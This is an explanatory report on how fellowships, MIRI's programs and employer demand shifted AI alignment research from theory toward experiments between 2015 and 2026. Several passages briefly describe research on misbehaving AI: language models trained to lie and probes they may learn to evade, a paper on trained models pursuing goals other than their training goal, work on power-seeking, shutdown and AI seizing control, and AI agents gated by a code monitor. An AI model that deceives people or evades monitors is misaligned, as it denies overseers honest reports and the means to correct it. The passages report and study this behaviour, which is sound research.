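# How training programs and hiring markets favored empirical over theoretical alignment skills

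## Theoretical and empirical alignment research, and how people enter the field

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend, including systems that become more capable than the people supervising them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reprints a list by Peli Grietzer and Tushant Jha of six things people mean by "alignment", ranging from preventing AI agents from seizing control to making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society. Head counts of the field usually use a narrower definition. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), for example, covers work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) and leaves out work on self-driving cars and biased software.

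Research on making AI safe takes two main forms. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on proofs, formal models and conceptual argument, while empirical alignment research relies mainly on experiments on trained models. One branch of theoretical research, agent foundations, seeks a mathematical account of agents, their goals and their reasoning. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The division between theoretical and empirical work also appears in the literature. A data-driven survey by Kirchner and colleagues, summarized in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), found five clusters of alignment writing, one of which was foundational theory.

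Between 2019 and 2025, most new alignment researchers came to do experimental work, while a shrinking share worked through mathematics and argument. Courses, fellowships and employers all contributed to this shift, since each selects people for particular skills.

### A project of each kind

One old theoretical problem is determining when an agent can trust its successor. Suppose an AI system takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is about to replace itself with an improved version that follows the same rule. To approve the replacement, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. In symbols, T must prove □φ → φ for every relevant statement φ, where □φ means "T proves φ".

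Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, blocks this. If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So a system that proved its own soundness for every statement would prove every statement, including the false ones. The agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker formal system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Theorists look for conditions under which trust carries over without that loss. They call this "tiling" because they want a design that repeats from one generation to the next. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has a separate entry for tiling, which names one researcher, Abram Demski, and gives a rough estimate of one to ten people working on it.

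In a typical empirical project, researchers train a language model to lie about some subject, then test whether a detector can tell its lies from its honest answers. The detector might use only the model's text, or it might be a probe, a small classifier that takes the numerical activity inside the network as its input. The results are the share of lies the detector caught and the share of honest answers it flagged by mistake.

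Empirical work of this kind follows steps regular enough to automate, and its results can be ranked on a leaderboard, unlike a proposed definition of trust between agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried in parallel to fix the same alignment failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods and a shared leaderboard, then wrote up a proposed fix as a short paper. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the target model under a fixed budget and sent the result to a separate evaluator that kept its test data hidden. Each run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if scores stopped improving.

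### What a newcomer has to learn

A newcomer to agent foundations needs to learn proof-based mathematics, usually including logic, probability and some theory of computation, and then a specialist literature. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists example topics: logical and updateless decision theory (updateless agents choose a whole policy in advance, not each act after seeing the evidence), bounded rationality (deciding well with limited computation), embedded agency (reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about) and Bayesian inference. Much of this literature is in forum posts rather than textbooks. Reaching an open problem might take a year for someone with a mathematics degree and several years for someone without.

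To start empirical work, people need enough machine-learning engineering to write and run the code that trains, modifies and tests models. A competent programmer can learn enough in a few months to reproduce a published result and vary it. Becoming a good empirical researcher also takes years, because choosing an experiment worth running is much harder than running one. These times are rough estimates, and people differ a lot. But beginners can produce something in the meantime, and they get some feedback from their experiments. A beginner in theoretical work who has defined the wrong thing may need an expert to point it out.

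### Work that is both

Plenty of alignment research combines theoretical and empirical work. Simplex, a small group, starts from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what a system must track to predict its future inputs. Its researchers then look for the predicted structure inside trained transformers, the networks behind current language models. Another group, Timaeus, draws on singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how networks learn. Its researchers build an idealized model of a neural network, derive measurements from it, and apply them to real networks during training.

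The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is more theoretical. Its researchers want a formal notion of explanation for a network's behavior that is good enough to predict rare failures. Arb Research describes their current target as a method that can be proven to estimate properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on many samples.

Agendas can also shift from theory toward empirical work. Shard theory began as an account of how an agent's values might form out of many competing influences, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes it as having become more of an empirical machine-learning program by 2024. Such shifts affect counts of theoretical researchers, as does the choice of categories. The 2024 edition lists Simplex and Timaeus under understanding existing models rather than theory, so a count of the theory entries misses a number of people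 who work professionally on mathematics.

### The route in

Most newcomers start with a course or a university reading group that lasts several weeks. Those who want to do research then apply for a fellowship, a paid program in which they work under a mentor for several months. The mentor is an established researcher who chooses fellows, proposes or approves their projects, and supervises them. A stream is the set of places and projects that one mentor or mentoring team offers. MATS, a large fellowship that began in 2021 as ML Alignment Theory Scholars, works this way. A fellow who does well leaves with a finished piece of work and a reference from the mentor, and uses both to get a grant or a job at a nonprofit or frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI).

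Fellowships have become the default way into the field, though labs also hire experienced engineers directly and some people arrive through a PhD. In spring 2026, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish a fellowship that year, and many programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Each fellow needs a mentor who can judge their work, so the balance of theoretical and empirical researchers among mentors limits the balance among fellows.

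### How many theorists, out of how many

Nobody has run a proper census of alignment researchers by type. The few estimates that exist are guesses based on looking at websites, so they should be used with some caution.

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collects earlier figures for full-time technical researchers: about 30 in 2017, about 50 in 2020, and fewer than 100 in 2021. Its own figure for 2022 is about 300. This combines researchers at a list of organizations, counted from web pages, publications and LinkedIn, with about 80 independents, academics and trainees identified from six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. Some of the increase from 2021 therefore comes from counting more widely. A September 2025 update using the same method and a longer list of about 70 organizations gave about 600.

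That 2025 list sorts organizations by subject, which allows a rough count of theorists. Three active groups labeled "agent foundations" have eight people in total, and ARC has four. That makes 12 out of roughly 620, or 2 percent. The list also counts ten at MIRI, but records its technical research as closing in 2024. The same count for earlier years gives 22 theorists in 2023 and 12 in 2018, when only MIRI and one two-person group existed. Because the list assigns each organization a single size for all years, these figures reflect which organizations existed, not how MIRI grew or shrank.

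The theorists' share in 2018 is much harder to estimate than their share in 2025. The organizations on the list that existed by 2018 add up to about 134 people, which makes the 12 theorists 9 percent. That total is surely too high, because it counts Google DeepMind's 2025 safety staff as if they had been there since the company's founding in 2010. Using the estimate of 30 researchers for 2017 instead, the same 12 make up 40 percent. The true share was probably between these two figures, and on either one it had fallen substantially by 2025.

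The annual *Shallow review* is organized by research agenda instead of by organization. It lists every agenda its compilers can find, with their guess at how many full-time researchers each one has. The guesses for agendas that appear in both the 2023 and 2025 editions are as follows.

| Agenda | Main tool | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by optimizing their output) | Experiment | about 1,000 | over 500 |
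| Capability evaluations (testing what models can do) | Experiment | about 63 | over 100 |
| Activation engineering (altering a model's internal activity to steer it) | Experiment | about 20 | 20–100 |
| Behavior alignment theory (formal models of power-seeking and shutdown) | Proof | 3 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of which concepts different minds share) | Proof | about 2 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | Proof | 2 | 3 |

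Any single row is weak evidence. The estimate for iterative alignment halved between 2023 and 2025 because the compilers changed their guess, not because half the people quit. A range of 1–10 would also hide a group's decline from nine people to two. Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group, posted corrections to his entry in the comments under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and the entry now gives the number as 2.

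The entries in the theory chapter of the 2025 *Shallow review* add up to between 14 and 73 people, with no figure for agent foundations. The closest matching entries from 2023 add up to about 30. These estimates show that the number of theorists stayed in the tens while empirical agendas had hundreds of people, but not whether it rose or fell in those two years.

The compilers also searched more thoroughly in 2025 than in 2023. In 2023 they included anything they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. By 2025, according to the review's *Methodology* page, they collected every arXiv paper with "AI safety" or "AI alignment" in its title or abstract and every post on the Alignment Forum, and asked about 50 researchers to check the draft. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. One person can appear under several agendas, so sums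 across entries count some people more than once.

Published work provides a second measure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists about 770 outputs under its research agendas for the year to November 2025. Theory accounts for 65 of them, about 8 percent, while red-teaming alone, in which researchers attack current models to see how they fail, accounts for 57. A staff member of AE Studio, an alignment company, pointed out that the titles listed for the company's three outputs did not match any real papers. A more serious problem for this comparison is that the review probably undercounts theory, because its compilers admit they mostly capture work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about.

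### A falling share is not a falling number

These figures are good evidence that the share of theorists fell. Whether the number of theorists also fell depends on the dates compared. The organization list suggests that it grew until 2023, then dropped when MIRI left technical research.

Theory's share of the field would have fallen even if no theorists had left. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, and at that rate a group that stays the same size loses half its share in a little under four years. The main question is therefore why theory failed to grow when the rest of the field did. Why particular theorists left is a separate and smaller question.

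Theory was still a visible part of the field in 2023, several years into the growth of empirical work. That year, a critic who put the number of alignment researchers in the world at about 300 complained that many of them were still doing speculative theory with little connection to real machine-learning models. He thought alignment was a machine-learning problem and wanted far more experiments. He didn't count the theorists, but his complaint is compatible with the available numbers. The theory chapter of the 2023 *Shallow review*, read generously to include work on cooperation between AI systems and on provably safe designs, comes to about 70 people, which would be nearly a quarter of 300.

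### Two explanations

One explanation for theory's failure to grow is that a shortage of mathematically trained mentors caused its decline and then prolonged it. A fellowship can take only as many theorists as its mentors can supervise. If few mentors can judge a proof about agents, few newcomers learn to write one, and few new mentors are available a few years later.

The other explanation is that theory first shrank as a share of the field, and the lack of mentors in fellowships is a result. On this account, theory shrank because employers wanted engineers, funders wanted results they could see, capable models became available to experiment on, and some senior theorists changed their minds about what was worth doing.

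If a shortage of mentors was limiting theoretical research, programs should have turned away capable mathematicians for lack of supervisors, and those they did train should have found jobs or grants available. Adding a mentor should also add researchers who stay in theory. If the shortage was only a symptom of decline, theory streams should have had trouble filling their places, or their graduates should have struggled to find paid work and moved to experiments. Hiring and funding should also have fallen before the number of mentors did. Both explanations could be partly true, since a decline that began for other reasons would still leave fewer people to train the next group.

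## How MIRI recruited mathematicians and then engineers, 2015 to 2020

In 2018 MIRI was nearly the only organization that paid people to do agent foundations research, and it ran its own programs to find researchers. It published its first agent foundations agenda in 2014 and held its first summer program for newcomers a year later. But by the end of 2017 MIRI was mostly looking for software engineers, and its training programs seem to have ended by early 2020.

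### Two or three weeks in summer

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program over three weeks in July 2015. The organizers planned it on short notice and would have canceled it if they had found fewer than 14 good participants. They looked for mathematical ability and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the program was apparently "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI".

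The next year's program lasted two weeks. According to MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), it was meant to help new researchers contribute to MIRI's technical agenda. A separate three-week series of talks and workshops brought in established researchers from universities and companies.

CFAR's 2018 announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, lists four skills for participants to work on. Three were CFAR's reasoning techniques, careful thinking about philosophically confusing problems, and forecasting how AI would develop. The fourth was alignment research itself, with crash courses in reflection (how a system can reason about itself), logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved or refuted) and decision theory. Participants also practiced research alongside MIRI staff. At the end they wrote up their ideas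 as blog posts, on subjects such as dependent type theory and conceptual problems with utility functions. MIRI (2018) judged the program "more mathematically flavored" than the previous year's and better at starting collaborations that continued afterward.

MIRI (2019) advertised the fifth program, held from August 9 to 24, as a retreat for mathematicians and programmers. Finalists had one or two Skype interviews, and participants received free food and lodging at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco.

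The program seems to have worked mainly by choosing people who already knew the mathematics, then introducing them to MIRI's problems and the researchers working on them. Two weeks is too short to teach someone much mathematics, especially when a good part of the schedule covers other things.

### Learning the mathematics from exercises

Newcomers could also prepare on their own with *Fixed Points*, a sequence of about 30 exercises that Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations research, published in 2018. It also included examples of how agent foundations researchers use the results. A fixed point of a function f is a value x for which f(x) = x. One of the simplest theorems about fixed points is that every continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has one. This is true because f(x) − x is continuous, zero or more at x = 0, and zero or less at x = 1, so it must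 equal zero somewhere in the interval.

Fixed points come up in agent foundations because agents reason about themselves and about others who are trying to predict them. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability p that an agent will press a button, and the agent reads the forecast and presses the button with probability f(p). The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists. But if the agent presses the button only when p is below one half, f is discontinuous and every possible forecast is wrong. The proof of Löb's theorem, the obstacle to an agent trusting its successor, uses a logical version of a fixed point, a sentence that refers to its own provability.

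None of this requires much more than a first course in logic, set theory or topology. Garrabrant had found the introductory class in every subfield of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. A strong undergraduate could probably have done most of the exercises, so a lack of advanced mathematical knowledge is unlikely to have been the main thing keeping people out.

### Workshops for programmers, and internships

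MIRI's other large program, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, was a series of four- or five-day workshops for programmers and computer scientists who wanted to start thinking about AI alignment. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes talks, classes, discussions and walks, covering reasoning skills, forecasting and different views of where the technical problems lie. The organizers recruited heavily among functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions and tend to like abstraction. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world.

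According to a comment on MIRI's (2019) forum post announcing that year's summer program, the program ran once a year, had more mathematics, and suited people interested in embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations, while the workshops ran about every two months and had more computer science. MIRI held eight workshops each year in 2018 and 2019, so by the end of the decade it was running far more events for programmers than for mathematicians.

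Internships gave people longer to show what they could do. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each, at a total cost of around $170,000. Six came in the summer and also attended the fellows program. MIRI listed some interns' theoretical work among its results for the year, including Alex Mennen's writing on how to observe AI systems safely while they optimize over toy worlds. But MIRI also used its extra money to raise intern pay, mainly because people with engineering skills had better offers elsewhere.

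### Six applicants for each summer place

In its review of 2018, MIRI reported more than 170 applications for 30 places in the summer program. The year before, it had received 50 applications for 20 places. Applications per place rose from two and a half to almost six, and MIRI described the pool as "extremely strong".

This is decent evidence that interest in trying theoretical work was growing faster than the number of places, but much weaker evidence of how many more theorists the field could have had. The program was free, accepted applications from programmers, and didn't require a career commitment. Interest in AI risk was also rising generally. MIRI didn't say how many applicants it would have accepted with more room, so we can't tell whether the number of places was the limit.

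MIRI offered fewer research jobs than summer fellowships. In 2018 it added three research staff, the best known of whom was Edward Kmett, a prolific developer in Haskell, a functional programming language. Judging from later figures, it had about 14 research staff at the end of that year, about half the number of that summer's fellows.

MIRI reported what came of the 2018 workshops but not how many summer fellows it hired. One workshop participant joined MIRI full-time, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to other safety organizations. A success rate can't be calculated without the total number of participants, but one full-time hire within the year is not many for eight workshops. The internships and prospects suggest that more hires would follow.

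### Why MIRI turned to engineers

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) announced a plan to hire around ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. Its earlier goal had been to grow slowly to 13–17 research staff and stay there. The first two engineers had already started. Jesse Liptrap had spent four years at Google and had a PhD in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at a search startup. Tarleton had also attended the first summer fellows program, so at least one of the engineers had come through MIRI's training for theorists.

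The plan depended on a new kind of research alongside agent foundations. Soares (2018), the executive director, explained that MIRI wanted to build software to test its researchers' intuitions, and to look for ways to build AI that would be easier to understand and align than systems trained by the usual machine-learning methods. Good engineers from many backgrounds could speed this up. Until then, Soares wrote, MIRI had only known how to make faster progress with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician".

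These mathematicians were atypical partly because MIRI needed people who could find their own problems and pursue them with little direction. Soares said MIRI had required an "extremely close fit" in research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth asking. An engineer, however, could implement an experiment that somebody else had thought of. In its 2018 review, MIRI called the skills for the new research "a lot easier to hire for".

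If MIRI could only use mathematicians who needed almost no supervision, as that account suggests, most of the 170 applicants would have been of little use to it as employees, however good they were at mathematics. It's hard to tell how much MIRI needed independent mathematicians because of the nature of the work, and how much because it had few senior people with time to direct others.

MIRI's engineers were also not doing the machine-learning engineering that most empirical alignment research now requires. In its 2017 plan, MIRI preferred engineers with machine-learning experience, but a year later Soares was telling applicants that they didn't need that, a PhD, or any earlier research experience, only roughly the ability of a very good Google programmer. Much of the code was in Haskell, and he promised new staff that their feedback would be whether their code type-checked or whether they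 had a proof. Few of the engineers were training neural networks. MIRI moved from mathematicians toward engineers before experimental alignment work grew substantially, and for partly different reasons.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default. MIRI worried that some results might help people build more capable AI, and its researchers found they could think more freely in private. Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers. It probably also made theory harder for outsiders to learn, since newcomers to agent foundations relied on what researchers chose to write up.

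### Ten planned, eight hired

By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff since announcing the plan, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20 (MIRI, 2019). Money wasn't an obvious obstacle, since annual spending had risen from about $1.9 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019.

In November 2018 Buck Shlegeris, one of MIRI's recruiters, guessed that MIRI would hire about ten engineers over the following year, and said he would have liked dozens. In 2019 he put the actual number at around five. He had raised the hiring bar since he started recruiting in late 2017, because he had come to think that small differences in technical skill made large differences to output in this kind of work. MIRI used unusual Haskell abstractions that made good programmers more productive if they understood them, but slowed down everyone else.

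Shlegeris gave two other reasons. MIRI had so little management that engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on, and he thought more management might have let it hire people who were excellent in other ways. It had also started offering candidates internships or trials before permanent jobs, so hires came later than he'd predicted.

So MIRI ended up wanting its engineers to work independently too. The new research opened MIRI to people with a wider range of backgrounds, and Soares said it had relaxed its requirements for research taste somewhat. But hiring engineers didn't end the shortage of people to direct the work.

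### How much progress the theorists made in 2018

While MIRI was recruiting engineers, agent foundations research continued. Garrabrant predicted how much progress its published work would make in 2018 and later scored the results on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest progress and 3 modest progress.

| Area | Central problem | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory | How an agent should choose when others can model or predict it | 3 | 2 |
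| Embedded world-models | How an agent can represent a world that is larger than it and contains it | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How an agent can hand work to another agent, such as its successor, and trust it | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How to stop parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own | 2 | 2 |
| Other | Work that cuts across these areas | 2 | 2 |

Progress fell short of the predictions in three areas and matched them in two, and the predictions were fairly low. Progress on embedded world-models would have looked better if it had included one more result, a proof that Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities as evidence comes in) can handle a basic problem that had led researchers to develop other methods. Garrabrant rated this result 2 but counted it toward 2017 because Sam Eisenstat had found it that year.

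These scores probably understate what MIRI's researchers learned. They cover only public work, and in 2018 MIRI kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected when he made the predictions. MIRI warned against using the scores to measure overall progress, and it registered no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would publish.

Subsystem alignment was one of the two areas that met their predictions. Its main output was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about how a trained model might itself become an optimizer with a goal different from the one it was trained for. Evan Hubinger worked on it as a MIRI intern, together with Garrabrant and three people outside MIRI. Hubinger joined the staff in 2019. A year later he was mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who soon produced public write-ups of their own. This is a very small example of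 how a training program can create new mentors.

### The programs stop and the new research fails

The last summer fellows program that MIRI's pages clearly record took place in August 2019. That December, MIRI said only that it was considering a shorter version for 2020. It expected to run ten of the workshops in 2020, but the last ones took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic. As of 2023, MIRI wasn't actively planning more workshops.

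The pandemic is the obvious reason for the interruption, since both programs brought people from around the world to live together in one building. MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas in March 2020. But the pandemic doesn't explain why the workshops still hadn't restarted three years later. By then MIRI had given up on much of the research it had wanted engineers for.

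MIRI announced this in its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Soares wrote there that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some of the staff involved left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them, while others tried to rescue parts of the research or turned to new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that MIRI had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

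In 2020, MIRI scaled back its newer, engineering-heavy research but continued its agent foundations work. It named two pieces of new mathematics as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be false. Appel had been a MIRI summer intern in 2018.

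### The agent foundations team leaves

MIRI didn't go back to recruiting mathematicians at this point. In a footnote to its 2024 strategy, MIRI (2024) said that the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and that it "didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". It stopped trying to add theorists while it still employed several who could have supervised new ones, which matters for whether a lack of mentors caused the decline.

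The same strategy put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's leaders now thought that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time and that governments had become more willing to consider a halt to AI development. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in another footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run and that MIRI should keep a substantial amount of it. But she mainly asked for more technical work in support of regulation and more empirical research staff, with agent foundations contributing theoretical frameworks.

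In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that the work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group with separate funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. A MIRI staff member commented under the announcement that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but he still thought it was good that the research existed.

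The researchers had no new employer. Someone helping them find a legal and financial home wrote that they hadn't yet agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda, though he thought they would be better off in an organization that believed in their work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of the main researchers on trust between successive agents, wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't secured funding. The decision process at MIRI, followed by grant and job applications, had taken much of his research time that year. He set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly, but didn't expect it to become his main income.

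Some MIRI employees still think the agent foundations team was a success. In the comments under a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), one of them, Duncan Sabien, gave his personal view that it had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. By contrast, he said, a later research push involving many people had produced essentially nothing, though he still considered it the right bet.

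MIRI advertised an eight-week fellowship for 2026, partly to find full-time staff. Fellows would choose a project in the first week and work on it under supervision for the other seven, much as in other current fellowships, but their supervisors would be MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

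## Why AI labs and safety organizations hired engineers and experimenters

MIRI wanted engineers who could decide for themselves what to work on, but never found many. The frontier labs and nonprofits that built up safety teams after 2020 could use far more people, because they had language models to experiment on and long lists of experiments that someone had already thought of. By 2024 most employers in the field wanted people who could run experiments quickly, and very few had jobs for theorists.

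### How the work divides

Suppose a team has built a probe that detects when a language model is lying. The team will want to know whether the probe works on larger models, on lies about other subjects, and on models that have learned to evade it. Five models, four subjects and three versions of the probe make 60 combinations, which different people can test at the same time. Each person needs to understand only the code and one part of the question, so someone who has never had an original idea about deception can still do useful work. The team also learns something from the combinations where the probe fails.

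Theoretical work is harder to divide among people, at least early on. A researcher trying to define what it means for an agent to trust its successor can delegate little until the definition is roughly right. After that, there may be lemmas to prove and special cases to check, and mathematicians do collaborate on those. The learning-theoretic agenda, for example, has a list of open problems for new researchers to choose from. But the person hiring for it still wanted someone who could get results with little or no guidance, similar to what MIRI had wanted from its mathematicians.

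So an experimental agenda with one good leader might employ dozens of people, while a second theorist often needs an agenda of their own. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement from around January 2026, Anthropic told applicants that it expects the most important AI research to be "big science" and that its staff work as one team on a few large efforts. It wanted people who prefer fast collaborative projects to long solo ones, a criterion many agent foundations researchers would not meet even if they could code.

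### Engineers after GPT-3

Before 2020, alignment researchers rarely needed large engineering projects. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did well at a surprisingly broad range of tasks. Few people thought GPT-3 was itself an existential threat, but it might already have had some of the faults researchers worried about in later systems, and they could now study those faults directly.

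Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, both started in 2021 with plans centered on experiments. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some of them had worked on GPT-3. Redwood's leaders included Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited engineers for MIRI. In one of Redwood's first projects, the staff tried to train a classifier to catch every story continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors wrote examples to fool it, and the staff retrained it on the ones it missed.

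In a 2021 forum post, an Anthropic employee wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, though it also wanted more researchers and operations staff. Several other safety organizations had told him they had the same problem. Experiments on a model like GPT-3 needed custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had invested in learning to build such software, and he thought this was evident in recruitment.

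He suggested that readers test themselves by asking whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Anyone who could contribute to PyTorch, a library that much of the field uses, could probably contribute to Anthropic's code, and the major safety labs would want to interview them that day. When he met people in person, he also asked what they thought about AI and the future, and looked for a nuanced answer.

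Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety. The only firm requirements were that skill and being easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems, comfort with machine-learning papers, and even having thought a lot about AI safety were desirable but not required, and several employees had at most one of these. Anthropic could therefore recruit people whom the software industry had spent years training. No industry trains people in agent foundations, so organizations hiring theorists had to find the few who had taught themselves or train their own.

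He also argued that the line between engineering and research was disappearing, because prototypes now needed serious engineering from the start. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, and one of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a communication protocol. Many engineers, he said, imagined that researchers came up with the interesting prototypes and left engineers to clean them up, so they applied for research jobs and did worse than they would have in engineering interviews.

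He was recruiting, so he had a reason to make engineers sound scarce and their work interesting. But a company gains little by advertising a shortage it doesn't have, and employers interviewed later described a similar situation.

### What employers told MATS in early 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others for 30 to 120 minutes each. They published the results that May as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a forum handle), Jones and colleagues. The interviews were anonymous and the report gives what MATS took to be the consensus, so readers can't tell how many people held each view.

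MATS sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who test a lot of ideas and learn quickly from the results. Connectors link experimental work to theory and start new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to contribute to the research but are best at managing people and projects. Its examples of Iterators included Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, and its examples of Connectors included Shlegeris and ARC founder Paul Christiano.

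| Employer or setting | Most wanted | Next | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people to manage |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer work on existing agendas |

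The labs' backlog included questions that had not yet been turned into experiments, so they especially wanted experienced Iterators who could design experiments as well as run them. They also required very strong software skills in almost every role. Small organizations usually formed around one Connector's idea and had little need for a second Connector. When asked whether a new "big ideas" person would help, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people already had ideas that were not. Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than labs and small organizations did. They were interested in research that connected current models to older ideas about AI.

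MATS partly inferred the preference for Iterators in independent research. Funders said they saw plenty of talented applicants but would rather have proposals on a few promising existing agendas than many speculative new ones. From this, yams and colleagues concluded that funders would prefer Iterators.

Most Connectors can design and run experiments, and MATS described them as using theory to choose between experiments, so "Connector" doesn't mean "theorist". Someone who only proves theorems about idealized agents doesn't fit any of the three types well. In a footnote, MATS said there were few opportunities for theorists whose work doesn't build on current AI methods. The following month, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team was leaving.

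Iterators were also easier to train than Connectors. An Iterator from outside the field might need six months or more of extra study, but could contribute early and was fairly easy to identify. A Connector needed years of reading and arguing with busy experts, and produced little visible work during that time. MATS saw many aspiring Connectors among applicants to its own and other programs, but few employers who wanted them. It decided to favor Iterators in admissions, while giving Connectors more room to develop and not judging them on short-term output.

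This is some evidence that weak demand held theory back. If programs had produced too few people with new ideas to meet employers' demand, MATS should have heard about unfilled jobs. Instead, it heard that there were too many inexperienced candidates. But nearly everyone it asked worked inside an existing agenda or funded one, and they may not be good judges of the value of new agendas.

### Objections to the 2024 study

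Several readers made that point. One said that asking current organizations how many Connectors they needed was like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations, because the answer depended on a complicated question of strategy for the whole field.

Another reader expected diminishing returns, because if 100 people already work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), the next Iterator will find most of the easy problems solved. The lead author answered that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, with ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. With enough managers and money, each agenda could probably take on more than 100 Iterators. But he also thought that five Iterators with one Amplifier and one Connector would get more done than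 30 Iterators alone. He meant the advice to hold only for months.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed that labs needed Iterators most, saying that managers were the most important role the team was hiring for and that one of its recent papers would have been impossible without research engineers. MATS counted research engineers as a kind of Iterator. It agreed that managers mattered, but pointed out that each manager lets an organization hire five to ten Iterators, so a training program should still produce more Iterators than managers.

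The most basic objection, on a different forum, was about the word "needs". A critic who favors theory argued that the study treated what current organizations wanted to hire as what the alignment problem required. He expected that newcomers would take the list as advice, fewer of them would try anything new, and funders would see even less reason to pay for new approaches. He wanted funders to support promising young people for several years while they thought about the hard parts of alignment from scratch.

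MATS answered that it was describing a job market with few jobs for theorists, not endorsing it. It changed the title, expanded the footnote, and said that it still supported some theoretical work. Ryan Kidd, who edited the study and helps run MATS, doubted that multi-year stipends would help young researchers much without mentors or useful feedback. He also invited experienced agent foundations researchers to become mentors, because that subfield seemed especially short of good ones.

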